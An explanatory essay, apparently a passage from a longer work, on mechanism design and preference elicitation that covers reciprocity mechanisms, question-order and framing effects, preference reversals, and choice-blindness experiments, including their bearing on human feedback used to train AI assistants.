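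*Mechanism Design and Intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) develops a theory of mechanisms for people who return kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Suppose a seller's cost is $0 or $80 and a buyer's value is $20 or $100, with each equally likely. The designer wants them to trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, at a price halfway between the two. If both are honest, a buyer with a value of $100 pays $50 to a low-cost seller and $90 to a high-cost one, for an average gain of $30. A selfish buyer would instead claim a value of $20, because paying $10 to a low-cost seller and losing the sale with a high-cost one raises the average gain to $45.

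Buyers who care about kindness do the same, as long as the mechanism is direct. Bierbrauer and Netzer measure the seller's kindness by how much more the buyer gets than a fair amount. The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least the seller could have left the buyer with, ignoring strategies that are bad for both. An honest seller in the direct mechanism leaves the buyer with exactly the fair amount, so the seller's kindness is zero. The buyer then has nothing to return and cares only about money.

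Now give the seller an extra message, which adds a surcharge of $\delta$ to the high-cost price, and give the buyer a similar message that demands a discount. An honest seller never uses the surcharge, but not using it is now a kindness, worth $\delta/4$. The buyer's utility is

$$U_b = \Pi_b + \lambda\,\kappa_s\,\kappa_b$$

where $\Pi_b$ is the buyer's average gain in money, $\kappa_s$ and $\kappa_b$ are the seller's and the buyer's kindness, and $\lambda$ is how much the buyer cares about reciprocity. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a surcharge of $40 makes $\kappa_s = 10$, so $\lambda\kappa_s = 1$. The buyer now values a dollar for the seller as much as a dollar of their own. Claiming a value of $20 would lose the sale with the high-cost seller and reduce their combined average gain from $60 to $50, so the buyer tells the truth. With a suitable discount on the other side, the seller does too.

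Both sides are honest because the mechanism includes two messages that nobody sends. Without those messages, honesty is not an equilibrium, however much both sides care about reciprocity. This construction also gets around Myerson and Satterthwaite's result that no mechanism with voluntary participation can secure every worthwhile sale. But it works only if nobody is selfish, and setting the surcharge and discount requires the designer to know how much people care about reciprocity.

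Daske and March (2024) emphasise that last limit in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*. They study people who are altruistic or spiteful but care only about how much everyone ends up with. The revelation principle holds for these people, so caring about others is not enough to make it fail. It fails when the value of an outcome depends on what others could have done instead.

A more cautious designer can try to make kindness irrelevant. Bierbrauer and Netzer show how to adjust the payments so that, if one person is honest, the other can't change that person's average gain by misreporting, and so neither can reward or punish the other. If honesty was optimal for selfish people, it remains optimal however much the participants care about kindness, and a direct mechanism is enough. The adjustment leaves each person's average gain and the designer's average cost unchanged, but the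 designer may have to cover a shortfall in particular cases.

### Payments that displace other motives

Mechanism designers usually assume that a payment adds to people's existing reasons to act. In a 2012 review of experiments, the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that incentives often weaken the ethical or social motives they were meant to supplement, but sometimes strengthen them.

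The best-known case is a field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

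One explanation is that the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teachers into a service parents could buy. Suppose a parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid the guilt of being late. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, the parent is 5 shekels better off than when being late meant feeling guilty. The parents may also have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, when they hadn't known how seriously the centre took lateness.

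VCG charges and peer-prediction payments rely on the usual assumption that payments add to people's other motives without changing them. But someone who answers a public consultation carefully out of a sense of duty might answer less carefully if offered a few cents per question. The calculation showing that honesty is optimal would then be based on motives that the developer's offer had changed.

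### Why a direct question is not a neutral starting point

It is natural to think of a direct question as a way to read people's values without influencing them, and to think of decoys and surcharges as interference. The examples above support an argument against this view:

1. Every elicitation procedure puts some set of options and messages in front of people.
2. Some people's preference between two outcomes depends on what else is in that set.
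3. A direct mechanism also has such a set, which leaves out every outcome that no report leads to.
4. Therefore these people can have one preference under a direct mechanism and another under a different procedure, and act on it sincerely both times.
5. Nothing in the theory identifies the preference under the direct mechanism as the real one.
6. Therefore a designer who asks directly has chosen which of the two preferences to collect.

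The first and third premises follow from what a mechanism is. The second is a factual claim, and how much it matters depends on how many people it applies to and how large the effects are. Psychologists have studied both at length. If only a few patients resembled type 1, a clinic could reasonably ignore the problem.

The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. A critic could say that a decoy is a distraction, so the choice from the smaller menu is the better guide to what people want. This is plausible for the magazine subscriptions and for the person who takes the salad when there is no burger, but less so for the patient who wants to avoid regret. The hospital setting draws attention to how much is at stake if the headache is serious, which the patient could overlook when choosing from the smaller menu. The smaller menu therefore seems better in some cases and worse in others. To tell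 them apart, the designer needs a view about which considerations ought to count, which the revelation principle doesn't provide.

The argument doesn't show that direct questions are worse than other procedures. Any other menu would also need a justification, and a designer who picks decoys could easily use them to steer people. If the clinic wanted type 1 patients to choose the direct setting because it saved doctors' time, it would only have to remove the hospital setting from the screen.

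### Putting the menus into the type

A defender of the revelation principle might reply that the clinic defined its types too narrowly. How a person responds to different menus is also private information, so it belongs in their type. If patients reported what they would choose from every menu, the machine could compute what they would have done under any mechanism.

Redefining types does help with some failures of the principle. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers a designer who doesn't know how common each type is, although the participants do. A mechanism that collects only their types can then do worse than one that lets an informed participant decide. If participants also report what they know about these frequencies as part of their type, the designer gets the missing information and the principle holds again, as long as the designer can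 count on them to play the best equilibrium.

Menu dependence is harder to repair, because people who have described how they choose from every menu still respond to the menu the mechanism gives them. In de Clippel's model, a person's type already includes their choice from every menu, and the designer may still need decoys. In the clinic, type 1 patients choose guarded from all three options but direct when the only options are guarded and direct. Suppose the clinic asks patients for their full descriptions, then gives guarded to those who report this one and direct to everyone else. Patients still face a menu of guarded and direct, so type 1 patients will misreport to get direct.

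The defender could go further and redefine the outcomes. "Guarded, with hospital available" would then count as a different outcome from "guarded, without hospital available", and type 1 would no longer be inconsistent. But the machine can't deliver the first outcome unless patients could have chosen hospital, so it has to reproduce the original menu, including the options nobody uses. The principle still holds, but it no longer allows the designer to ignore indirect mechanisms, which was the reason for using it.

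The fuller reports would also be very long. With three options there are 6 possible rankings without ties, but 24 possible ways of choosing from every menu. With four options there are 24 rankings and 20,736 ways of choosing. With ten options, a person would have to say what they would choose from each of 1,013 menus, and they may not know what they would choose from most of them. To find out, the designer would have to show them the menus one after another, and seeing one menu might affect how they choose from the next.

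### Menu dependence and lasting change

Menu dependence doesn't require anyone's preferences to change over time. Type 1 can consistently choose guarded when offered three settings and direct when offered two. If the clinic removes the hospital setting and later restores it, type 1 goes back to guarded. This is a problem for the designer because no single ranking of the settings fits both choices.

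An **elicitation shift**, by contrast, is a change that elicitation causes in a person's preference, not only in their answer. Suppose a patient first thinks about serious causes of headaches when they see the hospital setting, and from then on chooses guarded even when the only other option is direct. The menu has changed how this patient will choose from other menus.

In principle, a clinic could look for the difference by offering two settings, then three, then the original two again. A patient whose preferences depend only on the current menu would choose direct, then guarded, then direct again, while one whose preference has shifted would still choose guarded the third time. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes similarly distinguish incentives that affect people only while in place from those that change the preferences people carry into later situations. The Haifa parents, who kept arriving late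 after the fine ended, fit the second pattern, but they would have behaved the same way if they had merely learned that the centres tolerated lateness.

Saran, Barlo and Dalkıran, and de Clippel all assume that each type has a fixed pattern of choices, however irregular. A designer can then look for a menu from which every type chooses as intended. But if seeing a menu changes the pattern, a menu that would have worked when a patient arrived at the clinic may not work a week later, when the assistant starts to answer their questions.

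## What a changed answer can mean

In March, the developers of the health assistant ask the five people how cautious it should be. Nina, the one in the middle, says 5. When they ask again in June, the question now mentions that a chatbot can miss the early signs of a serious illness, and Nina says 7.

Her preference may or may not have changed. If she meant to answer honestly both times, there are five possible explanations:

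1. **Random error.** Nina preferred 5 all along, and in June she misread the scale or pressed the wrong key.
2. **No preference.** She has no view on the matter and gave a number because someone asked for one.
3. **Constructed preference.** She has mixed feelings about caution and works out an answer each time from whatever is on her mind. The June question put missed illnesses on her mind. Without the reminder she would arrive at 5 again.
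4. **Learning.** She hadn't known that chatbots miss such signs. She cares about the same things as in March, but now thinks that a more cautious setting serves them better.
5. **Lasting change.** The question made her care more about safety, and she will go on preferring 7 after she has forgotten the wording. This is the clearest case of an elicitation shift.

Strategic misreporting differs from all of these because Nina would have to prefer one number and deliberately report another, expecting a better result. Someone who misreads the scale has no such purpose, and someone without a preference has nothing to misrepresent. In the other three cases, Nina really wants 7 when she says 7. To test for strategy, the developers could tell a random subset of people that they will take the mean of the answers, and tell the rest that they will take the median. Only people who answer strategically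 have a reason to exaggerate more when told about the mean.

### No opinion or mixed feelings

Survey researchers have long disagreed about which explanation is most common. Zaller and Feldman (1987) report in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that when interviewers ask people the same political question twice, a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse blamed much of this instability on **non-attitudes**, where people with no real opinion oblige the interviewer by picking an answer more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people's attitudes are stable, and that vague questions make the answers look unstable.

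Zaller and Feldman offered a third account, in which people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. They used a 1987 telephone survey about income guarantees, aid to Black Americans and government services. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample to say what came to mind before answering each question. Almost everyone made relevant comments, averaging about four per issue. About 40% made comments on both sides of an issue within one interview, and about two-thirds did so over two interviews a month apart.

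This is hard to reconcile with the idea that much of the public has no thoughts on such issues. But people can have thoughts about an issue without having made up their minds, and asking them to think aloud may have brought up conflicts they would otherwise have ignored. It may also have steadied their answers, which changed less between interviews than is usual in such surveys.

The two explanations are just as hard to tell apart in data for training AI. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed this as a non-attitude. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and they classed this as a constructed preference. The scores alone were not enough to classify either case. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference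 about, whereas a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

### A model of asking

Let $\theta_0$ be Nina's preference before she hears the question, $q$ the question with its exact wording, and $\theta_1$ her preference as she answers. If she is honest, her report $r$ is

$$\theta_1 = T(\theta_0, q), \qquad r = \theta_1 + \varepsilon$$

The function $T$ describes the question's effect on Nina's preference, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero. Mechanism design usually assumes that $T(\theta_0, q) = \theta_0$ for every question, so that there is only one preference to find. If Nina has no preference beforehand, $\theta_0$ is blank. After the interview, her preference stays at $\theta_1$ if it rests on learning or lasting change, but lapses if she constructed it just for the interview.

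A person who reports a preference of 7 may have had a preference of 7 that the question didn't change, a preference of 5 that the question raised by 2, or a preference of 5 that they reported with an error of 2. Averaging reports from thousands of people cancels out the errors, but the result is still the average earlier preference plus the average effect of the question, and we can't separate the two using these data.

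### Designs that separate the explanations

The developers can learn more by repeating the question, varying it or leaving some people out. The table shows what each explanation predicts if Nina's case is typical of a large group.

| Explanation | Same people asked in September, without the reminder | Reminder shown to a random half in June | App settings chosen later, by people asked in June and people never asked |
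|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers near 5 | No average difference | No difference |
| No preference | Answers unrelated to earlier ones | No average difference | No difference |
| Constructed preference | 5 | A difference that ends with the reminder | No difference |
| Learning | 7 | A difference, unless everyone already has the fact | A difference |
| Lasting change | 7 | A difference that persists | A difference |

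A **repeat after a delay** shows whether answers are stable, but a stable answer need not reflect a preference between the options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the one on top. This person would make the same choice every time, as would a rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer. Developers have to change the order of the options to find out whether it determines the answer.

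A **randomised frame** assigns people by chance to different versions of a question, which may vary in order, wording or another feature. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the average answers must come from the versions. But the comparison gives only the difference between the versions' effects. If both versions raise people's answers by 2 points, the two groups' averages will match, even though both are 2 points above where they started.

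An **unasked control group** provides the missing starting point, but only if the developers can measure its preferences without asking the same question. Suppose the question moves people from 5 to 7 the first time they hear it and has no further effect. If the developers ask both groups at the end, everyone says 7 and the developers can't detect the effect. The last column of the table therefore compares the settings people choose in the app.

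Learning and lasting change still look alike in much of the table. To tell them apart, the developers could first tell everyone that chatbots sometimes miss early signs of illness, and then vary the reminder. If people had only been learning that fact, the reminder should no longer affect their answers.

### Preference reversals

The best-known case of one person giving two incompatible answers comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs of bets was:

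- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets, one safe and one a long shot, are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

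Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Random error would cause reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what it would produce if each student had a single underlying preference, and no possible mix of preferences fitted the figures. Indifference would fit better, if students chose at random and then priced the bets carefully, but it is not a good explanation either. The students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and just as high when they reversed as when they didn't.

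Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the bets differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downward, but not far enough for a long shot. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, the size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work in Las Vegas, and *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

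Carelessness does not explain the result. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, answered everything three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving the final ones. Eleven still reversed at least once. When the researchers explained the inconsistency to these eleven, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

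In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student prefers a near-certain 400 points to a long shot at 1,600, but prices the long shot at 550 and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein talks him through a "money pump". She sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 401. He has lost 149 points and holds neither bet, and she could start again. He sees the point at once and concedes that he might change something, but he can't find an answer he would honestly change. He would still be happier playing the safe bet, and he still thinks the long shot is worth more than 399.

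This rules out lasting change in his case, because pricing the bets did not replace the preference he had shown when choosing. He also hadn't learned anything new about the bets. Constructed preference fits best, with one ranking for choosing and another for pricing. But he may instead have a single preference, which his choices express correctly and his prices distort. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above their average payout, but priced the safe bets only a few cents too low. The reversals prove that choices and prices can't both accurately reflect one ranking, though people could still have one. If people judge chatbot answers in a similar way, developers who collect paired comparisons and developers who collect numerical ratings could train opposite preferences into their models from the same raters.

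### Making up one's mind because someone asked

Suppose Nina first thinks about how cautious a health assistant should be when she answers the March survey. She takes the question seriously, remembers a friend whose doctor dismissed a headache, and settles on 7. In June she says 7 again.

She had no preference before March, but her answer was not random, so it was not a non-attitude in Converse's sense. She constructed a preference and then kept it. The definitions overlap here because one concerns how a preference forms and another concerns how long its effects last. Strictly speaking, the survey created a preference rather than changing one, and $T$ took her from no preference to a 7.

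The economist Douglas Bernheim suspects that this is how people usually arrive at overall judgments. A person may be worried about money, pleased with their work and bothered by a mosquito bite, yet have no overall judgment of how they are doing until a choice or a question requires one. On this view, a developer can't expect people to have already formed a preference about most of the questions they might be asked.

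The case also weakens a common test of whether a preference is genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues count stability over time as one sign, but Nina would pass a repeat test even though she formed her preference during the survey. If the March question had instead reminded her of a friend who spent a night in an emergency department for nothing, she might have settled just as firmly on 3. To detect this, the developers would have to vary the wording the first time people consider the matter, then ask everyone the same neutral question months later.

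### Learning a fact from the wording

Bernheim gives an example of how learning can change a choice. Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears, but wrongly remembers that the yellow box contains bananas, so she picks yellow. If she looked inside, she would pick red. Her ranking of the boxes would change, but not her ranking of the fruits.

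The settings of a health assistant are more like boxes than fruits, because people want them for what they lead to, such as fewer missed illnesses or fewer needless trips to hospital. If the June question taught Nina something true about how often chatbots miss illnesses, it changed her preference about the dial but not what she ultimately cares about. That still counts as an elicitation shift, because the question changed how she ranks the settings. But she would probably welcome the change, and going back to her March answer would mean serving a preference she now considers uninformed.

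One sentence can affect an answer in several ways at once. Nina may already have known that chatbots miss illnesses, in which case the reminder only drew her attention to it. She may have taken the reminder as a hint that the developers had seen many such cases. A true sentence can also mislead by leaving out a relevant fact, such as how many healthy people a cautious assistant sends to hospital. Giving everyone both facts beforehand would show how much of the change came from missing information, though any remaining effect of the reminder could come from either attention or the hint.

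### Honest answers to a loaded question

Suppose the developers use the median, which is strategyproof here, and the June question changes only Nina's preference, from 5 to 7. The reports go from 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 to 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The median rises from 5 to 7 and the mean from 5.4 to 5.8, although everyone reported honestly both times.

Strategyproofness doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't cover how people came to have the preference $\theta_1$ they report. The person at 9 can't move the median by exaggerating, but could move it by 2 points if they wrote the question.

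In this example the median does even worse than the mean, because it moves by the full amount of Nina's shift while the mean moves by a fifth of it. If the question had instead moved the person at 8 to 10, the median would have stayed at 5 and the mean would have risen to 5.8. So someone who wants to steer the median only has to sway people near the middle, who may also be the easiest to sway if their answers reflect mixed feelings.

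Asking Nina whether she is happy with the result won't reveal the problem, since she wants 7 and gets it. The economist Robert Sugden made a similar point about "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how the options appear. Their supporters say that nudges make people better off by their own judgement. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sugden's imagined case of a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises the benefits. Thomas thinks he has decided correctly, but if he then reads a medical website that emphasises the opposite, he may wish he had refused. We can learn little from his approval right after the nudge, because the nudge produced it.

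### Whether a true preference lies underneath

One response is to look for what Nina really wants, however the question is worded. Economists who study irregular choices often treat them as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. This approach is called **preference purification**. Its best-known advocates, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, appeal to what people would choose if they had complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

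The case for purification starts with choices that nearly everyone would correct. Some households pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. It would be odd to say they prefer the higher bill, and giving Norma pears doesn't respect her wishes. If developers may correct for a false belief, forbidding them to correct for a distraction seems arbitrary. Developers also need a standard for judging a loaded question worse than a fair one, and what people would want if they were thinking clearly is an attractive candidate.

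Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests that the more plausible version of preference elicitation looks for the preferences a person ought to have, given their own desires and commitments, and would have if they were rational. This doesn't require people to already have a complete ranking in mind.

The frame may still affect a person's choice even after every mistake is removed. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose Joe had perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control, but the same feelings. He would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasons didn't settle which mattered more, he could still take whichever was displayed more prominently without making an error.

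They also cite an experiment in which students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to double its value, so at least one of these valuations is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Thoma grants the purifiers' claim that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that their project can still fail. Suppose someone is choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near the countryside. They pick the first after a bad journey and the second when the estate agent's office has pictures of nature on the wall. Rationality may require them to settle on one ranking, but rationality and their own desires might not determine which one. Until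 they settle, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them by their own standards. The student with the two bets was in this position. He could have become consistent by lowering one price, but said that this would be "just to make myself look rational".

The critics' argument is strong when people have to weigh things they care about, as they do on the caution dial. It doesn't apply to correcting false beliefs, which Infante and colleagues largely accept in cases like the electricity bills. Bernheim's position is between the two sides. He calls true preferences fictions, but would still set aside any choice based on a misunderstanding of the options' consequences. He would leave any conflicts among the remaining choices unresolved. For example, if someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and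 $5 to them.

In Nina's case, the developers would first ask whether either answer rests on a mistake. If she said 5 in March because she believed that chatbots never miss an illness, they can discard that answer and use 7. If she knew the facts both times and the wording only changed what she was thinking about, her preference is somewhere from 5 to 7, and so is the group's median. Other wordings might widen the range. The developers still have to choose a single setting for the dial, and they can't determine from Nina's answers where in the range it should be.

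## Experiments on whether asking changes preferences

To show that a question changed Nina's preference, an experimenter needs a randomized comparison and a second measurement of her preference after the interview. Few experiments have both. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden came closest, by misleading people about the answers they had just given.

### Swapped faces

In a *choice blindness* experiment, a person chooses between two things, and the experimenter then hands over the rejected one as if the person had picked it. Most people don't notice, and many explain why they like it better. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked whether the trick affects what people choose afterwards.

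Forty people, mostly students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter passed them a photograph as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other face. They rated both faces, went through the remaining pairs, and then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any tricks.

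People repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. They noticed a third of the swaps, including those they mentioned only when the experimenter asked at the end whether anything had seemed strange. After the swaps they missed, they returned to their original choice 43.8% of the time and otherwise chose the face they had turned down minutes earlier. At the end, they also rated every face on its own, out of ten. They rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the one they had turned down if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points above it if there had.

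People may have warmed to a face partly because they had held it and looked at it for longer, but a second experiment suggests that the extra viewing time doesn't explain the whole effect. In that experiment, 20 people looked at some of their rejected faces for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected them. They stuck to their first choice in 78% of those pairs, compared with 62% among 20 others who had been through the card trick. The groups were small, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

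This is good evidence of a changed preference because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse, and both later choices and separate ratings moved toward the face people believed they had chosen. But everything happened within one session, and some people may have repeated what they thought was their earlier answer in order to look consistent.

Developers don't normally deceive raters about which option they chose, but Johansson and colleagues suggest that the same change in preference could happen without deception. Someone who prefers A may pick B by accident, conclude that they must like B, and come to prefer it. If so, a mistake by a rater who spends three to five seconds on each comparison might change what that rater prefers. Nobody knows how often this happens, because people can't report mismatches they never noticed.

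### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists had claimed since 1956 that choices alter preferences. Their evidence came from *free-choice* experiments, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people's ratings of two options can move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Nina's ratings are a little imprecise, and she gives two paintings 6 out of 10 each when she really likes the first at 6.5 and the second at 5.5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the first. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 6.5 and 5.5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, and the choice seems to have caused it, although it only revealed a difference that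 already existed.

Chen and Risen tested whether choosing changes preferences by having some people rate paintings twice before choosing among them. These people's ratings spread apart in the same way as those of people who chose after the first rating and before the second, even though a choice they hadn't made yet could not have caused the spread.

Later experiments corrected for the problem, some by subtracting the spread that appears when the choice comes last, and others by making the choice uninformative. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations were flashing on a screen too fast to see, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols, but people still gave higher ratings to the destination they thought they had picked. A follow-up found that some of the changes lasted up to three years.

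An early meta-analysis, available when Johansson and colleagues were writing, found four experiments that dealt with the objection, with an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 experiments that corrected for it and found an average effect of about 0.4. So choosing does seem to change what people like, though by less than the older experiments suggested. Critics also argue that picking between options people cannot see is hardly a choice.

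The card trick also avoids Chen and Risen's objection, because chance determines which face people believe they chose. Johansson and colleagues compared everyone who received the left-hand face with everyone who received the right-hand one, regardless of which they had originally wanted. In the final ratings, the two groups' preferences differed by 0.73 standard deviations, well above the average for the corrected free-choice experiments, perhaps because people had to give reasons for a choice they believed was theirs.

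### Political opinions a week later

An AI system's objective depends more on people's opinions about policy than on their taste in faces, and a change that fades within an hour may matter little. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested political opinions and followed up with participants after a week.

In the first of two experiments, 140 people at a Swedish university used a tablet to mark how much they agreed with 12 policy statements, for example that the state should take over schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree. A random half of the participants only read out their position, and the other half also explained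 it. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. The table gives the share of answers that had crossed the midpoint since the first survey.

| Type of answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
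|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Comparing the first row with the last exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they felt less sure of their original answer, and such answers might have drifted anyway. The fair comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and all the unaltered ones, because the alterations were made at random. By this comparison, the effect was smaller but present in both experiments. After a week, about 26% of the altered answers in the first experiment had crossed the midpoint, against 12% of the unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27% and 17%.

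Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale by the second survey than those who had only read it out. Talking for longer didn't add to the change. Developers often ask raters to justify their choices, partly in the hope of getting more careful answers. These results suggest that justifying a choice may also strengthen whichever position the rater is defending.

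These two experiments give the clearest evidence of an elicitation shift of any described here. Random error can't explain the results, because it would have moved altered and unaltered answers equally. The trick also gave participants a false belief about themselves but no information about schools or the environment. Some participants may still have remembered the false answer a week later and repeated it. And because the cause was a falsified record, the experiments don't measure how much an ordinary question would shift preferences.

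People often don't notice when their survey answers have been altered, even on serious subjects. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each person's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original view.

Whether the effect lasts or spreads is less certain. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapping faces changed preferences in the short term, but the change was gone a week later. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on the issues that divided the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People noticed at most 22% of the alterations, and the exercise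 shifted how they intended to vote. But voting intentions did not change when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used the same method in Argentina, in person and online (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). They also found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that part of the original opinion survived. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

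Strandberg's second experiment is a close replication, but the same laboratory ran it. Given the Argentine result, a changed answer about one policy may not carry over to a decision as familiar as a vote.

### Ordinary questions

Two older lines of research involve no deception. One tests whether answering a survey changes what people later do. Researchers ask a random group whether they intend to vote, exercise or give blood, ask another group nothing, and then record what both groups do. In 2016 Wood, Conner and colleagues pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to roughly 60%. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are less likely to publish tests that find no effect.

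Unlike most studies of preferences, these experiments have a control group that was not asked, so they show that asking affects behaviour. They are weaker evidence that asking changes preferences. A question about giving blood may remind people that they already wanted to do it, or make them feel they have committed to it. Either would change their behaviour without changing whether they prefer giving blood to staying at home.

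The other line of research varies the order of questions in opinion polls. In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, were each honest and trustworthy. It asked a random half about Clinton first.

| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points among people answering their first question and by 3 points among people answering their second. Because the order was random, random error can't easily explain this difference. The most likely explanation is that people judged the second man partly by comparison with the first. A pollster who always asked about Clinton first would have found a 10-point lead for Gore, and one who always asked about Gore first would have found an 11-point lead, so neither would have noticed the effect of question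 order.

The poll shows that people construct answers from what is on their minds. It can't show whether their opinion of either man changed permanently, because nobody interviewed the respondents again. Order effects still matter for AI feedback, because a rater who has just read an alarming answer may judge the next one more kindly, and the reward model will learn from that judgment as if it depended only on the answer being judged.

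### Swapped answers in AI feedback

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the card trick to the kind of comparisons used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected.

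The 50 participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus. They were then shown the other explanation instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for being "specific and accurate".

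That participant was not typical. Wu used language models to trace where the content of each explanation came from, and checked the results by hand:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the swapped answer. A third fitted the original choice, as if people had written the reasons they already had in mind without reading the page closely. Nine people had noticed the swaps without objecting during the task, and described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

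Wu argues that choice blindness "does not merely hide preferences; it *changes* them", citing the Swedish work on faces and politics. But Wu's experiment doesn't test this, because nobody asked the annotators to compare the same answers again. It shows that people will let a substituted label pass, but not that their values changed or even that they came to like the substituted answer better.

A developer might check quality by showing raters their earlier choices and asking for confirmation, but would learn little from it if raters approve most choices they never made. The 91% figure may not carry over exactly to professional tools, because they often keep both answers in view and Wu's page displayed only one.

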